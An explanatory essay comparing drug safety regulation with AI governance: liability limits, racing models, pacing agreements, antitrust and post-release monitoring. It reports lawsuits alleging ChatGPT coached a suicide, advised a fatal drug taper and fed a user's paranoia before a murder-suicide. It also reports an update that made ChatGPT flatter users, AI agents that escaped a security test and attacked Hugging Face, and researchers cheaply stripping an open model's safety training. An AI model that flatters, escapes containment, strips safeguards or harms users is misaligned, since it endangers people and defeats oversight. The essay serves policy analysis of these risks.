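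The justices held that a firm escapes such a suit only if it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for a warning and the agency made clear that it would not allow one. In September 2024 the lower court applied this test and revived the claims because the FDA's letter had not ruled out every warning about the fractures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Claims Over Merck Osteoporosis Drug Fosamax Labeling Are Back on* (2024). In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Merck's appeal, which allowed 1,046 cases to continue, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (2025). Merck did propose a warning before the FDA demanded one, so it was not simply careless, but it settled for less than the agency was willing to consider.

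### When the harm is larger than the firm

A firm that loses a lawsuit can pay no more than it has. Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000. That person will take too little care and will take up dangerous activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. Shavell's example is an electricity company worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. He also mentions that drugs with bad side effects could ruin even a large company.

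Suppose that a precaution lowers the yearly chance of an accident from *p*₀ to *p*₁. Let *H* be the harm the accident would do, and *W* the most that the firm can lose. The precaution is worthwhile for society if its yearly cost is less than:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H*

A firm that fears only lawsuits will pay for it if the cost is less than:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × the smaller of *H* and *W*

The figures below are invented for illustration. In both cases, care cuts the yearly chance of harm from 1% to 0.1%.

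| | Drug | AI accident |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it happens | $5 billion | $2 trillion |
| Most the firm can lose | $5 billion or more | $50 billion |
| What care saves society each year | $45 million | $18 billion |
| What care saves the firm each year | $45 million | $450 million |
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Does the firm pay for it? | Yes | No |

The drug firm's interest matches society's. Five billion dollars is a realistic sum, close to the $4.85 billion that Merck agreed in 2007 to pay to settle Vioxx claims. The AI developer, by contrast, skips a precaution that would save society eighteen times its cost. The developer would need to have about $111 billion at risk before the precaution paid for itself.

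Some developers, or the companies that own them, are worth more than that. A firm with $500 billion to lose would save $4.5 billion a year by taking the $1 billion precaution, so it would take it. It would still refuse one that cost $10 billion, although society would gain $18 billion from it. Shavell showed that a negligence rule gives a slightly stronger incentive, because a careful firm then owes nothing. The firm with $50 billion would save $500 million a year instead of $450 million, which is still less than the $1 billion cost.

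The same problem distorts the firm's decision to release the model at all. Even with the precaution, a 0.1% annual chance of a $2 trillion accident costs society an average of $2 billion a year. The firm counts only $50 million of this, so it would release a model whose total benefits were far smaller than the expected harm.

A developer's leaders may have reasons other than money not to risk other people's lives, and they and their families could be among the victims. The calculation shows only how much of their caution could come from fear of lawsuits.

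Drug firms can also face claims they cannot pay in full. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing claims over OxyContin that far exceeded its assets. Its owners, the Sackler family, had taken about $11 billion out of the company in the preceding years. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a settlement that would have protected the family from further suits, and in 2025 a judge approved a new one worth about $7.4 billion. Claimants will recover only a fraction of what they say they lost.

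### When nobody can trace the harm

An injured person must also work out whom to sue. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this problem from the firm's inability to pay, because economists had often treated them as one. The distinction affects which remedy works. If victims trace only one harm in four, the drug firm in the example saves $11 million a year by taking care, so it no longer spends $20 million on the precaution. Fourfold damages would restore the incentive if the firm could pay them. Higher damages achieve nothing for the AI accident, because the firm would already lose everything it owns.

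Researchers can trace a drug's harm by comparing people who took it with people who did not, as they did with Vioxx.

No such comparison is possible when a criminal uses AI in an attack. Suppose a group breaks into a hospital's computers with help from several models, one of them running on the group's own machines. The hospital may never learn which models the group used. Even if it does, the developer can reply that the group would have managed without its model. The patients harmed had no contract with the developer, never saw a warning and could not have declined the risk. Judges have often been reluctant to make a manufacturer pay for a crime that someone else committed with its product.

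Harm can also be easier to trace with AI. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer may have a record of the full conversation, which is far better evidence than a patient's memory of which pills he took. Most of the lawsuits so far rely on such records.

### Lawsuits against AI developers

Families have filed a growing number of suits against OpenAI over deaths they blame on ChatGPT. Several concern users who took their own lives. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* describes one of these, in which the complaint uses the language of product liability and calls ChatGPT a defective and dangerous product. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports a similar suit from October. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed, among other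 things, his "misuse" of the chatbot.

One recent lawsuit resembles a drug case. Wan Bowen, a software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and asked ChatGPT about reducing her medicine. Her parents allege that the chatbot drew up a schedule that took her from a full dose to none in about 25 days. She died in February 2026, and they sued in October. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, her neurologist said that such advice from a doctor would have been malpractice. OpenAI replied that it had since retired the old model and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. No court has ruled on the case.

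Other suits involve harm to people other than the user. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California court, and Soelberg's estate sued in a federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the second suit as a duplicate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge refused in April 2026, partly because encouraging harm to others is a separate question from encouraging self-harm.

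Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists two more claims. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT failed to recognise the threat in the accused gunman's messages. James Gates alleges that the chatbot helped his wife plan to poison him, although prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

These are allegations, and an early ruling that lets a suit go ahead does not settle whether the developer is liable. Courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product, or whether its answers are closer to speech or a service. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI, another chatbot company, but the parties settled in January 2026, before any higher court ruled. Liability also works best for harms like the ones in these suits, where each case involves a few victims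 and a known model, and OpenAI could easily pay even a large award.

### New liability rules and the insurers' retreat

The European Union has gone furthest in changing the law. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but need not show that the firm was careless. A court can order the firm to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the link once the victim has shown that it is likely.

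Under the EU's product liability directive, anyone who suffers damage may claim, whether or not they bought the product, and a firm does not owe less because a third party contributed to the harm. The directive also makes claims easier to prove, but it cannot make a firm pay more than it has. A firm can generally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when the product went on sale, and that defence could cover many defects in AI. The European Commission dropped a companion directive on AI liability in 2025.

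US senators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and allow suits over them in federal court. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from many claims over errors when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish certain information about their models.

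Other politicians want to override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The June 2026 House bill that would require audits of the largest developers would also freeze state consumer protections for three years, according to Tech Times. Such proposals mainly target laws that states have written for AI. Ordinary liability law might survive them, depending on the exact wording, which lawyers would fight over as they did in the Levine case.

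Congress has never given the makers of prescription drugs a general exemption from state lawsuits, but in 1976 it gave one to the makers of medical devices. The Supreme Court has applied that exemption to devices that passed the FDA's strictest review. An AI developer with the same protection but no regulator would not have to satisfy an agency first or answer to a jury later.

Insurers might have filled some of the gap by charging careless developers more, but many have tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Some specialist insurers sell AI cover, but in small amounts.

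AI developers have little reason to buy liability insurance for damages beyond what they could pay themselves. Shavell pointed out that someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 loss spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay. For a developer with $50 billion that insures against a $2 trillion accident, that share is 97.5%.

Governments could make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that this tends to make firms more careful only when insurers can observe how careful the firms are. Otherwise, a fully insured firm has less to lose and may take less care. An insurer can check whether a chemical plant has installed a safety valve, but would find it much harder to judge whether an AI developer had searched seriously for a dangerous capability.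 American nuclear operators must carry insurance and share a pool that brings the total to about $16 billion, and the law caps what they owe beyond that. They also need a government licence to operate.

### Liability instead of licensing

Dean Ball would rather rely on the courts than on a licensing agency. In the debate that Shapira published, Ball argued that a firm should be free to release new technology as long as it does not act with gross negligence or reckless disregard, since civil law already holds it liable for deaths and damage. He said a licensing agency would struggle to define safety for a system that can do almost anything. He also expects that people whose jobs or businesses are threatened by AI would use the agency to block products that would benefit everyone else.

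Liability has other advantages over a licence. A court judges harm that has happened, while a regulator has to predict it. Harmless products reach the public without delay. Victims receive money, which the FDA's approval process does not give them, and their lawyers can force a firm to hand over internal documents that it would not show a regulator voluntarily. The firm also decides how to prevent harm, and it usually knows its product better than an official does.

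Tegmark replied by asking whom a company would pay if everyone were dead, and Ball agreed that lawsuits would not help then. Ball's own example of a harm too large for lawsuits was a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage. He would address such dangers with specific defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and he doubts that the dangers justify requiring a licence for every powerful model.

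Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to make liability work for disasters that would bankrupt a firm. When a developer's carelessness causes a small accident that could easily have become an enormous one, the court would add punitive damages for the risk it took. The developer would pay for the possible catastrophe while it still had the money. This would help if small accidents tended to come before large ones, and if juries could estimate how close a disaster had been. It would also need a change in the law, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. Under that limit, a near miss that did $10 million of harm would cost the developer about $100 million, a tenth of what it saved in one year by skipping the precaution in the example.

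Shavell's remedies include direct regulation of safety. A firm that must take a precaution before it may operate will take it, however little it has to lose. But the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and a firm that has complied still doesn't pay for the harm that remains likely. Because every remedy has a flaw, Shavell suggested combining them. Prescription drugs are handled this way, since a firm must satisfy the FDA before it sells a drug and may have to face a jury afterwards.

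## Patents for drugs and a race for AI

A firm can fear a faster rival more than a lawsuit. Drug firms have some protection from rivals, because nobody else may sell a copy of a new drug for years after the FDA approves it. AI developers have very little, so the same delay for testing can hurt them far more.

### What a delay costs a drug firm

An American patent lasts 20 years from the application date. Drug firms usually apply before they begin human trials, so testing uses up much of the term.

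Congress gives some of this time back. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a firm can extend one patent by half the time it spent on human trials and all the time the FDA spent on its application. The extension cannot exceed five years or leave the drug with more than 14 years of patent life after approval.

Data exclusivity protects drug firms separately from patents. Makers of generic copies rely on the original firm's trials instead of repeating them, but for five years after the FDA approves a new chemical drug, they generally cannot use those trials to get a copy approved. For biologic drugs, which come from living cells, the period is 12 years. Both periods start at approval, so a delay before approval does not shorten them.

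Suppose that a firm expects 11 years of patent life after approval, then decides to run another one-year trial. The trial uses up a year of the patent, but the extension grows by six months if it is still under the limits. The firm therefore has 10.5 years without a copy instead of 11. It also waits a year longer for its revenue, which is a serious cost, but no copy will go on sale before its own drug does.

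### How long an AI lead lasts

An AI developer can keep its model's files secret, but it cannot stop a rival from training another model that does the same work. Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) cites a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column hostile to Anthropic, puts Meta's open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones. That figure is rough, and the leading closed developers may be closer to one another.

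If a lead lasts four months, a developer that holds its model back for 90 days loses three-quarters of it. A draft of President Trump's executive order set that limit. The final order set it at 30 days, which would use up a quarter of the lead. The drug firm above would lose about 1% of its protected time by waiting 90 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that the 90-day window has a real drawback, because labs that take part release their models later than labs that don't. They still think it is worthwhile, given the danger of cyberattacks.

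A developer that loses its lead may still keep its customers, because companies that have built software around one model may not switch when a slightly better one appears. But the developer has to decide what to do before it knows whether they will stay.

### Why both firms skip the tests

In an invented example of this pressure, two AI developers compete for a prize worth $100 billion. If both test their models fully, each has an even chance of winning and expects $50 billion. If only one tests, the other wins 80% of the time. The developer that skips the tests then expects $75 billion, after subtracting an expected accident loss of $5 billion, and the one that tests expects $20 billion. If both skip, their chances are even again and each expects $45 billion after the same accident loss.

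Now suppose the firms have something like a drug patent, so a few months' head start matters little and skipping raises the chance of winning to only 52%.

| What the two firms do | What the firm expects without exclusivity | What it expects with exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| It skips, its rival tests | $75 billion | $47 billion |
| It tests, its rival skips | $20 billion | $48 billion |
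| Both skip | $45 billion | $45 billion |

Without exclusivity, the firm earns more by skipping testing, whether or not its rival tests. The same is true for the rival, so both skip testing and each ends up $5 billion worse off than if both had tested. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or ignorant of the danger. With exclusivity, the firm earns more if it tests, regardless of what its rival does.

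Skipping becomes unprofitable once it adds less than five percentage points to the chance of winning. Lawsuits could also make it unprofitable in the unprotected race, but only if they raised the firm's expected accident loss from $5 billion to more than $30 billion. That loss includes only what the firm would pay, so harm it could not pay for would not change the table.

Firms that compete repeatedly have a further reason to test. Suppose the two developers race again with each new model, and each stops testing for good once the other skips it. A firm that skips gains $25 billion now and loses $5 billion in every later race. Testing pays only if the firm values each race at least 83% as much as the one before it. The firm must also be able to see whether its rival tested. If it thinks the current race may decide all the later ones, because the winner's AI will improve itself, the threat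 of future losses has no effect.

### Drug firms race too

A defender of the argument from drug safety can object that drug firms race too and are still careful. A patent covers a particular molecule, so a rival can treat the same disease with a different one. In 2004 the economists Joseph DiMasi and Cherie Paquette found that the median time before the first drug of a new type faced a competitor had fallen from 10.2 years in the 1970s to 1.2 years in the late 1990s. Vioxx, for example, reached the American market only months after Celebrex, a similar painkiller.

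The objection is partly right, because drug firms do feel competitive pressure, and it may have influenced how Merck handled Vioxx. But being first matters less when each product has its own patent. The cholesterol drug Lipitor was the fifth of its kind in the United States, yet it became the best-selling drug in the world.

A firm can even overtake the leader by running a careful trial. Bristol-Myers Squibb's immune therapy Opdivo was ahead of Merck's Keytruda in lung cancer when Bristol-Myers Squibb tested it as a first treatment in a broad group of patients. The trial failed in 2016. Merck had limited its own trial to patients whose tumours had high levels of a protein that made them more likely to respond, and Keytruda took the lead.

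Drug firms also race under a rule that stops them from skipping tests. Bristol and Merck could choose different trials, but neither could sell its drug for lung cancer without running a trial. In the example, the approval requirement leaves only the row in which both firms test.

Patents alone did not make firms test their drugs, since patents existed long before the 1938 Act. The patent on sulfanilamide had expired by the time Massengill made its elixir, so that case fits the account of an unprotected race. Thalidomide fits it less well, because Merrell held the American licence and still pressed the FDA for a quick decision. A firm can hurry even without a close rival.

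### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, extended this kind of reasoning to any number of competitors. Their model has four main assumptions:

- Each of *n* teams wants to build the first powerful AI. Its capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
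- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, so a team gains less by taking risks. Exclusivity would also reduce that gain.

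Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

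If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, teams in a two-team race choose complete safety, while teams in a five-team race choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

Things get worse when the teams know how they compare. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions just far enough that the second team gains nothing by trying to catch up. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. For *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

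| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

In this table, more teams and more knowledge both increase the danger, but this isn't true in every case. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals. When skill and enmity both matter little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

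AI developers are probably closest to the last row, since they publish test scores with each release and rivals can try the new system the same day. Publishing capability scores could therefore speed up a race, though outsiders need them to judge the danger. The model does not cover publishing what precautions a firm takes, which could reassure a rival that fears others are cutting corners on safety.

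Armstrong and colleagues point out that their model could be extended to include uncertain information, different levels of enmity and a race that unfolds over time. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Its race happens once and has one winner, whereas in practice several AI developers earn billions of dollars at the same time. The teams get no warning from small accidents, and precautions never help a team to win, although in practice a safer AI model may attract business customers.

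In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race and based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety win the race if the prize is close, which harms society. A drug firm's prize is usually years away, while some AI developers think theirs may be close.

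Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that one firm slowing down alone would reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than a limit kept by all firms. In his model, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three labs keep to a common limit on research, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 6%. If only one lab keeps to that limit, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance falls only to 57%.

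Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls his figures illustrative. If he starts from 25% instead, the common rule still cuts the risk to about 4%, but the reduction is much smaller. He also finds that labs would slow down if each published all its findings immediately, because none could get ahead. This is consistent with the result on public capabilities. A leader has reason to hurry when it can see a rival close behind, but not when the rival already has all its findings.

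### The industry asks for a common brake

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following week, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

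The statement did not call for a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports disagreement among the signers. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing and Meta declined to comment.

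On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said that developers must slow down. Anthropic, which in February had dropped its own pledge to pause, would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whether or not its rivals did. Limits on the rate of progress, however, would need coordination among companies in democratic countries and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei argued that companies could gain time for safety work this way "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

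Anthropic thus offered to do alone what would slow it down least, and made the steps that would slow it more depend on its rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised the same access for evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward". In the replies quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, none of them promised to slow down alone.

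Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This is close to the argument for self-governance, since it offers one firm's restraint as a reason not to impose limits on the whole industry.

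The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

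Firms that ask to slow down together are behaving as the two-firm example predicts. Each would rather have both firms test than neither, but does not want to test alone. A firm in the lead might also want everyone to slow down so that it can keep its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That motive would not explain why firms behind Anthropic agreed, unless they too expected limits to keep out newcomers.

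The simple model does not explain why firms sometimes slow down on their own. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training and work on its next model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. The attack may have led OpenAI to expect a larger loss from an accident, at least for a while. In the example, a loss above $30 billion is enough to make a firm test regardless of what its rival does.

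*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race or pause, and suggests that a firm's belief in the danger also matters for joint action. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race and cannot sustain a permanent joint pause. A firm that does not believe in the danger therefore has no reason to join the others, so an agreement may fail because firms disagree about the facts as well as because they compete.

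### Antitrust law

American AI firms risk breaking antitrust law if they agree among themselves to slow development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. If the court saw no other purpose in the agreement, a safety justification would be unlikely to make it legal.

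The Supreme Court heard a similar justification in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, and argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a private group could not decide otherwise.

The drug industry shows that courts have reason to be suspicious. Some makers of brand-name drugs paid generic firms to delay selling a cheaper copy, so patients paid more. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that such payments can break antitrust law even when the brand-name firm has a patent.

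AI developers can still do a good deal together. Holland & Knight distinguishes a collective promise to slow down from joint investment in safety research, where each firm sets its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint research and standard-setting partial antitrust protection. Developers can also let in outside evaluators without any agreement with a competitor, but none of these steps would stop a rival from going faster.

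Amodei therefore wants the government to mediate talks or waive antitrust restrictions. According to Townhall, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also oppose an exemption, which the article's summary calls "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because firms that meet to discuss how fast to develop models could easily go on to discuss prices. Gan suggests separating standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, though he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

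A law that applied to every developer would avoid most of the problem, because firms that obey the same statute have not conspired. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative that opposes his plan, quotes Amodei calling regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to pace development. Drug firms need no pact to run Phase 3 trials, because the FDA expects each firm to run them. Even the vaccine makers' joint pledge of 2020 only committed them to a standard that regulators had already set.

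### Competition with China

An American law or agreement would not bind Chinese developers. In May 2026 Trump postponed his executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that he said the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. The order asked only for voluntary reviews, so even a mild measure can seem too much of a hindrance to a government that thinks it is in a race.

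Governments may also accept more danger than a firm would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. A race would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

Drug regulation has less of this problem. A Chinese firm that wants to sell a medicine in the United States must satisfy the FDA, so skipping trials at home does not help it reach American patients. The United States could impose a similar rule on Chinese AI models sold to Americans. That would protect American developers from careless competitors in their own market, but it would not stop China from using a more powerful model for hacking or war.

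Amodei wrote that the United States could take part in a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead. He hoped it might give safety researchers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If the American lead is shorter than that, a slowdown of that length would require either China's agreement or some other way to slow Chinese developers.

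## Watching for harm and withdrawing a product

A firm that cuts testing short to keep up with its rivals has to rely more on spotting harm after release. The FDA also expects to find problems at that stage. Through post-market monitoring, it collects reports about a drug for as long as the drug is on sale, and it can act on what it learns.

### How the FDA watches a drug

A drug's maker must tell the FDA about every serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days, according to the AI Now Institute's *Comparison of FDA Mechanisms and AI Regulatory Proposals* (2024). The firm has to report a case even if it doubts that the drug caused the reaction. Doctors and patients can also send in reports, but most don't. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the typical study, 94% of side effects went unreported.

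Side-effect reports work best for injuries that rarely happen without the drug, such as liver failure in a healthy young adult, and work badly for common illnesses, such as the heart attacks linked to Vioxx.

In 2007, after Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to search for harm and not only wait for reports. The agency built Sentinel, a system that uses the records of insurers and health systems. For example, the FDA might ask how many people had a stroke within 90 days of starting a certain drug. Each organisation runs the same program on its own records and sends back totals without names. The FDA then compares these totals with those for patients on another treatment.

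The blood thinner Pradaxa shows why reports of harm need to be compared with rates under other treatments. After the FDA approved it in 2010, the agency received an unusually large number of reports of serious bleeding. A first search of insurers' records found that bleeding was no more common among patients starting Pradaxa than among those starting warfarin, the older treatment. Doctors had probably reported bleeding more readily because the drug was new. In 2015 a more careful FDA study of older patients found more stomach and bowel bleeding with Pradaxa than with warfarin, but much less bleeding in the brain.

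If the FDA finds a danger, it can order the firm to run a new study or to strengthen the label. The strongest label change is a boxed warning, printed at the top in a black frame. The agency can also restrict who gets the drug. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, but required prescribers, pharmacies and patients to register. Women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. These controls let doctors use a drug that Frances Kelsey had kept off the market, while protecting the people it endangered most.

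Most withdrawals are voluntary. If a firm refuses to withdraw a drug, the FDA must offer it a hearing before cancelling the approval. The health secretary can suspend a drug at once if it poses an imminent hazard, as happened in 1977 with the diabetes drug phenformin.

### What turns up after approval

In a 2017 paper in *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one serious safety problem that led the FDA or the firm to act. There were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 public safety alerts. The first problem typically came to light 4.2 years after approval.

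Other studies give different figures because they count different things. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved on early signs of benefit between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) later had a safety action, which could be any new warning on the label. Six drugs gained a boxed warning and two left the market for safety reasons.

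Antibody drugs received new boxed warnings, the most serious kind, at a rate of 3.4% a year, according to *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*. The rate was only 0.9% a year for boxed warnings that came without an earlier, milder warning on the label, so monitoring often gave doctors some notice.

These drugs had already passed years of trials. Nobody has a comparable count for AI models, but developers test them for much less time, so they should expect to find many problems after release.

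Approval also removes much of a firm's reason to hurry with further research. Steven Woloshin and colleagues looked at 614 follow-up studies that firms had agreed or been obliged to run in 2009 and 2010. Five or six years later, firms had completed about half of the studies and had not started a fifth of them. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on condition that the firm later confirms the benefit. Of 104 applications with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had at least one trial past its original planned completion date.

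Trials are delayed partly because patients who can already get the drug have little reason to join. But the firm also has a reason to delay, since it may lose its product if the results are bad.

Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long withdrawal can take. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011. In 2019 a trial of about 1,700 women found that it did not work. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the maker contested this and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, while the firm still needs the agency's consent to sell the drug.

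### Switching off a model

An AI developer can withdraw a hosted model much faster than a drug firm can recall a drug, because the model runs on computers the developer controls, whereas some patients still have the recalled pills at home. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad decisions. It began removing the update three days later and finished in about a day.

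A developer may still be reluctant to switch off a popular model. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT to make way for a newer model, and within days it restored GPT-4o for paying customers who had complained. OpenAI did not remove the model for safety reasons, but a developer that found a danger in a popular model would face similar complaints.

Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In 1937 the FDA could track down Elixir Sulfanilamide because Massengill had made only 240 gallons of it. Anyone who has the weights can copy them at almost no cost, and the copies never run out or expire.

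The new owner can also remove the model's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish largely undid the safety training of an open model from Meta, using one graphics processor and less than $200. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the state's AI safety law, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that "the genie is out of the bottle" because countless open models are already available.

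Open models also have safety benefits, since outside researchers can study them and defenders can run them without anyone's permission. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. His company's business is hosting open models, but his point has merit because outsiders can check an open model without relying on its developer.

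If open models trail the best hosted ones by only a few months, withdrawing a dangerous hosted model gives people those months to prepare. After that, someone may publish a model with the same ability.

### What AI developers must report

A developer has to learn of a harm before it can withdraw the model that caused it. Developers of hosted models are well placed to do so, because they can store conversations and count failures and total uses. But the records belong to the developer, and officials have no equivalent of the FDA's Sentinel system for searching them. When people run an open model on their own machines, perhaps nobody has such records.

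Officials therefore depend on what developers tell them. The main reporting rules are:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | Any serious and unexpected reaction | FDA | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
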